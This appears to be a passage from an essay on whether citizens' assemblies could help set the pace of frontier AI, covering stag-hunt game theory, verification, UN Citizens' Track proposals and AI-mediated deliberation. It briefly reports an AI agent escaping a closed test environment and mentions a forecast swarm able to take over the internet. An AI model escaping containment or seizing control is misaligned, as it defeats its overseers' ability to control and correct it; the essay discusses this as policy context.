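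Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity could serve as a limit by itself. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, learning from text. It does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

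Altman and Brockman said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly written in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but it admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this.

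### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, think a global citizens' assembly could be part of that mechanism. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials resist binding rules at home mainly by arguing that China would win if America slowed down, so the international race keeps the domestic one going.

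People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does. Landemore and Tang think this one is closer to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the others go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, and one would leave only for fear that another will.

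The tables show what one player gets in each game. The numbers are invented, and the game looks the same from the other side.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 5 | 2 |

| Stag hunt | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

The two games differ only in the value of racing while your rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown (5 against 4), so you race even if you are certain that your rival will not. In the stag hunt, you would rather slow down together, but it is safe to do so only if you are more than two-thirds sure that your rival will too. Adding players makes this harder. If there are six companies and a single defector spoils the slowdown for everyone, each company would need to be about 92% sure of each of the other five.

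Companies that all want to slow down may still race. Landemore and Tang conclude that these companies need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes.

### Which game are they playing?

The answer depends partly on how dangerous the players think racing is. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4, and racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. Racing alone is then worth less than the slowdown once the chance of disaster passes 20%. If a disaster is worth −20 instead of 0, that threshold falls to 4%. Someone who put the chance at 10% would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma in the first case and a stag hunt in the second. Two governments with identical interests could also be playing different games if only one of them believes its safety researchers.

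Some company behaviour fits the stag hunt. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the American government to back an international slowdown. Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence, though, because a company that expects no agreement loses little by asking for one.

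The governments fit the stag hunt less well. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins closely matches the first table. The sides are also unequal, which neither table shows. Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown that keeps the American lead in AI, and he would maintain export controls while seeking an agreement with China. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an invitation to stay behind. If even one player values a lead above a shared slowdown, cooperation in a stag hunt fails, because the others know that this player will race and so they race too.

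Verification may help even if the first table is the right one. Racing alone is worth 5 only while the rival keeps pacing. If the rival notices and races too, the payoff drops to 2. If the rival has a chance d of noticing, racing is worth 5 − 3d on average, which is less than the 4 from pacing together once d is above one-third. Good inspection can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, as long as the rival notices before the lead becomes decisive. Recursive self-improvement makes this condition harder to meet, since a lead of a few months could grow quickly.

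Tang emphasized rules more in an essay published eight days earlier, *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). It argues that if promises are voluntary, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, as a model. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so it relied on some coercion as well as trust.

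### Could an assembly be the witness?

The evaluators Amodei and Altman promised to admit would do the verifying. Landemore and Tang object that when a company brings in evaluators to judge it by its own thresholds, a rival has little reason to trust them. A rival government has even less reason to do so.

An early case supports them. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company to give, but the redactions also prevent Anthropic's competitors, who have the strongest interest in checking the conclusions, from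 doing so.

Landemore and Tang's proposed witness is an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. A witness has to see what happened, understand it and be believed. People chosen by lottery have an advantage in being believed, because they don't own AI companies or need to win elections. But they are much weaker at seeing and understanding what happened. They could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on inspectors. A government that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to trust an assembly that repeated their findings.

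An assembly could still choose the inspectors or approve their terms, decide which thresholds they apply, and tell the public whether a company had given the inspectors the access it promised. Inspectors can't easily do these things for themselves. This would answer the complaint that companies set their own tests, without asking residents to judge computer code.

Independence from governments would be harder to secure. In a lottery weighted by population, about 35 of 100 members would come from India and China and about four from the United States. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members could criticise their government and still be safe at home. Chinese officials might have similar doubts about an assembly funded by Western foundations. Organisers could hold secret votes and raise money from several regions, but a government that dislikes a finding will probably look for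 reasons to reject it anyway.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) recommended sortition for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly, which would begin with climate change. There is some evidence that people can deliberate across borders and languages. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of such assemblies, about 2,000 randomly selected Europeans have taken part in ten panels organised by European Union institutions. However, those participants shared a parliament and a body of law, which members of a world assembly would not.

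In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that if we had a few years, the right course would be to hold meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. She cautions, however, that "we may not have that much time."

### The Citizens' Track in Geneva

The campaign for a Citizens' Track takes a slower route, through the United Nations. It published its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), in July. Its central request is for "docking points", places in the official process where UN bodies and summits would have to hear and consider the conclusions of panels around the world. The campaign also asks funders to support local assemblies and the institutions that would connect them, and asks organisers to share good briefing materials.

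Drawing on the experience of climate negotiations, Davies and colleagues expect public participation to bring policy closer to what people want, give communities more say over AI, and hold companies and governments to account. Accountability seems the least certain of these. A docking point guarantees the public a hearing, but hearings that don't require a reply have had mixed results.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Citizens' Track campaign took part outside the official meeting. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists it among the organisers of a day of associated sessions, where participants asked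 for more than symbolic inclusion of the communities that AI affects.

CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" as a recurring theme in the co-chairs' summary, but does not mention docking points or citizens' panels. Such engagement usually involves companies, campaign groups, universities and technical bodies, so it is closer to Edinburgh's stakeholder assembly than to a citizens' panel. The campaign was evidently still asking for changes on July 31, when it published recommendations for the next Dialogue. That meeting will be in New York in May 2027, within the six-to-twelve-month timeline Amodei gave in September for a swarm able to take over the internet.

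### Who would carry out the recommendations?

No world authority can order a company to stop training a model, so none could carry out a global assembly's decisions. Critics conclude that public engagement should happen locally, where a council can act on it. Snohomish County can decide how its staff use AI and where companies build data centres. Residents also know their schools and hospitals better than a laboratory in San Francisco.

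This is a good argument for local panels on local questions, but not on the pace of frontier AI, which no county controls. Some reformers would therefore link local discussions. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists as one option a network of partners who hold local dialogues within a common framework, with a global report that combines the results. The Citizens' Track on AI ran workshops in September on a toolkit for such community assemblies. A common framework would help a great deal, because panels have so far answered such different questions that their views on pace are hard to combine.

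A slowdown may not need a world authority, because a handful of companies under two governments do most of the frontier training. A national panel in the United States could report to Congress, where one draft bill would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The companies could also promise in advance to respect a panel's answer to the question that Altman and Brockman say society must settle.

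A national panel would have a clearer route to a decision than a global assembly, but it would not represent people in other countries as well. It seems sensible to start with national panels in the countries that host frontier AI companies, give them the same question and evidence, and publish their answers together. If panels in the United States and China independently favored the same limit, each government would have some evidence that the other's public supported it, but would still have to verify what the other's laboratories were doing.

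### Panels take months and models change monthly

A public panel that starts work on one generation of models may finish during the next. Amodei says that a slower pace would give society more time for public deliberation, but this is circular if the public is supposed to help choose the pace. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests in *AI governance* that deliberation might slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. Deliberation would have this effect only if companies waited for the result.

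One reply is to give panels questions that do not go out of date. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Officials could then act within hours, and an assembly could judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. The same approach could work for the pace of AI development. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A panel could decide how sure evaluators must be of this before training continues, and who has to prove it. Those answers would not change with each new model.

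Standing panels would also save time. In Snohomish County, about ten months passed between the council's vote to hold an assembly and the first weekend, while the meetings themselves took five weeks. A permanent panel of 60 could replace 15 members every three months, so that each member served for a year and at least 45 always had some experience. Members would need less preparation for each new question and could meet at short notice. But members who spend a year with the same officials and experts may start to think like them, and companies would have longer to lobby the panel's members. Regular replacement reduces both problems but does not remove them.

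### AI as a mediator

According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary, AI tools could extend public deliberation from tens or hundreds of people to far larger groups, which would make the results more representative.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known experiment in Science in 2024. People in small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The group saw the statement with the best combined ranking, criticised it and received a revised version. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The team repeated the result in an online assembly that resembled the British population.

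A preference of 56% is only slightly above even, but an AI mediator can produce a draft in moments and serve thousands of groups at once. The experiment tested whether people could agree on a text, which is a smaller task than learning about an unfamiliar danger. The system did not check facts, and the participants mostly worked from opinions they already had. Lisa Argyle and colleagues published another experiment in 2023, in which an AI assistant suggested more considerate wording to people arguing online about gun control. Participants reported better conversations, but their views on policy did not systematically change.

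These tools would shorten drafting and make it easier to run many groups in parallel. They would do little to shorten the ten months before a first meeting or the wait for a government's reply, and members would still need time to think. Some designers would also let AI models simulate the participants. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in an essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, because it replaces real participation. A simulated resident could at best predict what people already think, whereas a panel is meant to find out what they would think after studying the evidence.

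AI summaries also create a conflict of interest when a panel is discussing AI. A panel on whether to slow Google DeepMind should not depend on the company's model to summarise members' views. Organisers could use an open-weight model, publish the original comments next to the summary and have members vote on the final text.

### Secret evidence and divided experts

Much of what a panel would need to know is confidential. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It offers three public measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would help a panel, but Anthropic produces the figures, so someone else has to check them.

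A panel could hear secret evidence in private, as some courts do. Its members would know more but could not explain their reasons to anyone else, which would weaken them as witnesses. For most questions about pace, it would probably be better to give members the evaluators' conclusions and a list of what the company had withheld, with its stated reasons. They could decide how much unexplained evidence they would accept before a company passed a limit. Some facts should stay secret even from them, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

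Members would also depend on experts who disagree, even about how to measure progress. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, while Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Members cannot settle that dispute, but they could choose a rule for handling it, such as requiring a company to stop for a review when any one of several agreed measures crosses its limit. This would make a dangerous model less likely to go unreviewed but would also cause more needless stops, and how to balance those two errors depends on what people value.

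The members would also need to hear about the harm that stopping could do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A slowdown also doesn't have to apply to everything. In a September interview, recorded in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to forms of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang wanted safe uses such as translation to keep speeding up, using the computing power that would otherwise go into systems nobody understands. A panel could recommend different speeds for different uses, an option that none of the polls on whether AI is moving too fast asked about. This would be harder for a company to carry out, because the same frontier model may translate a letter and attack a network.
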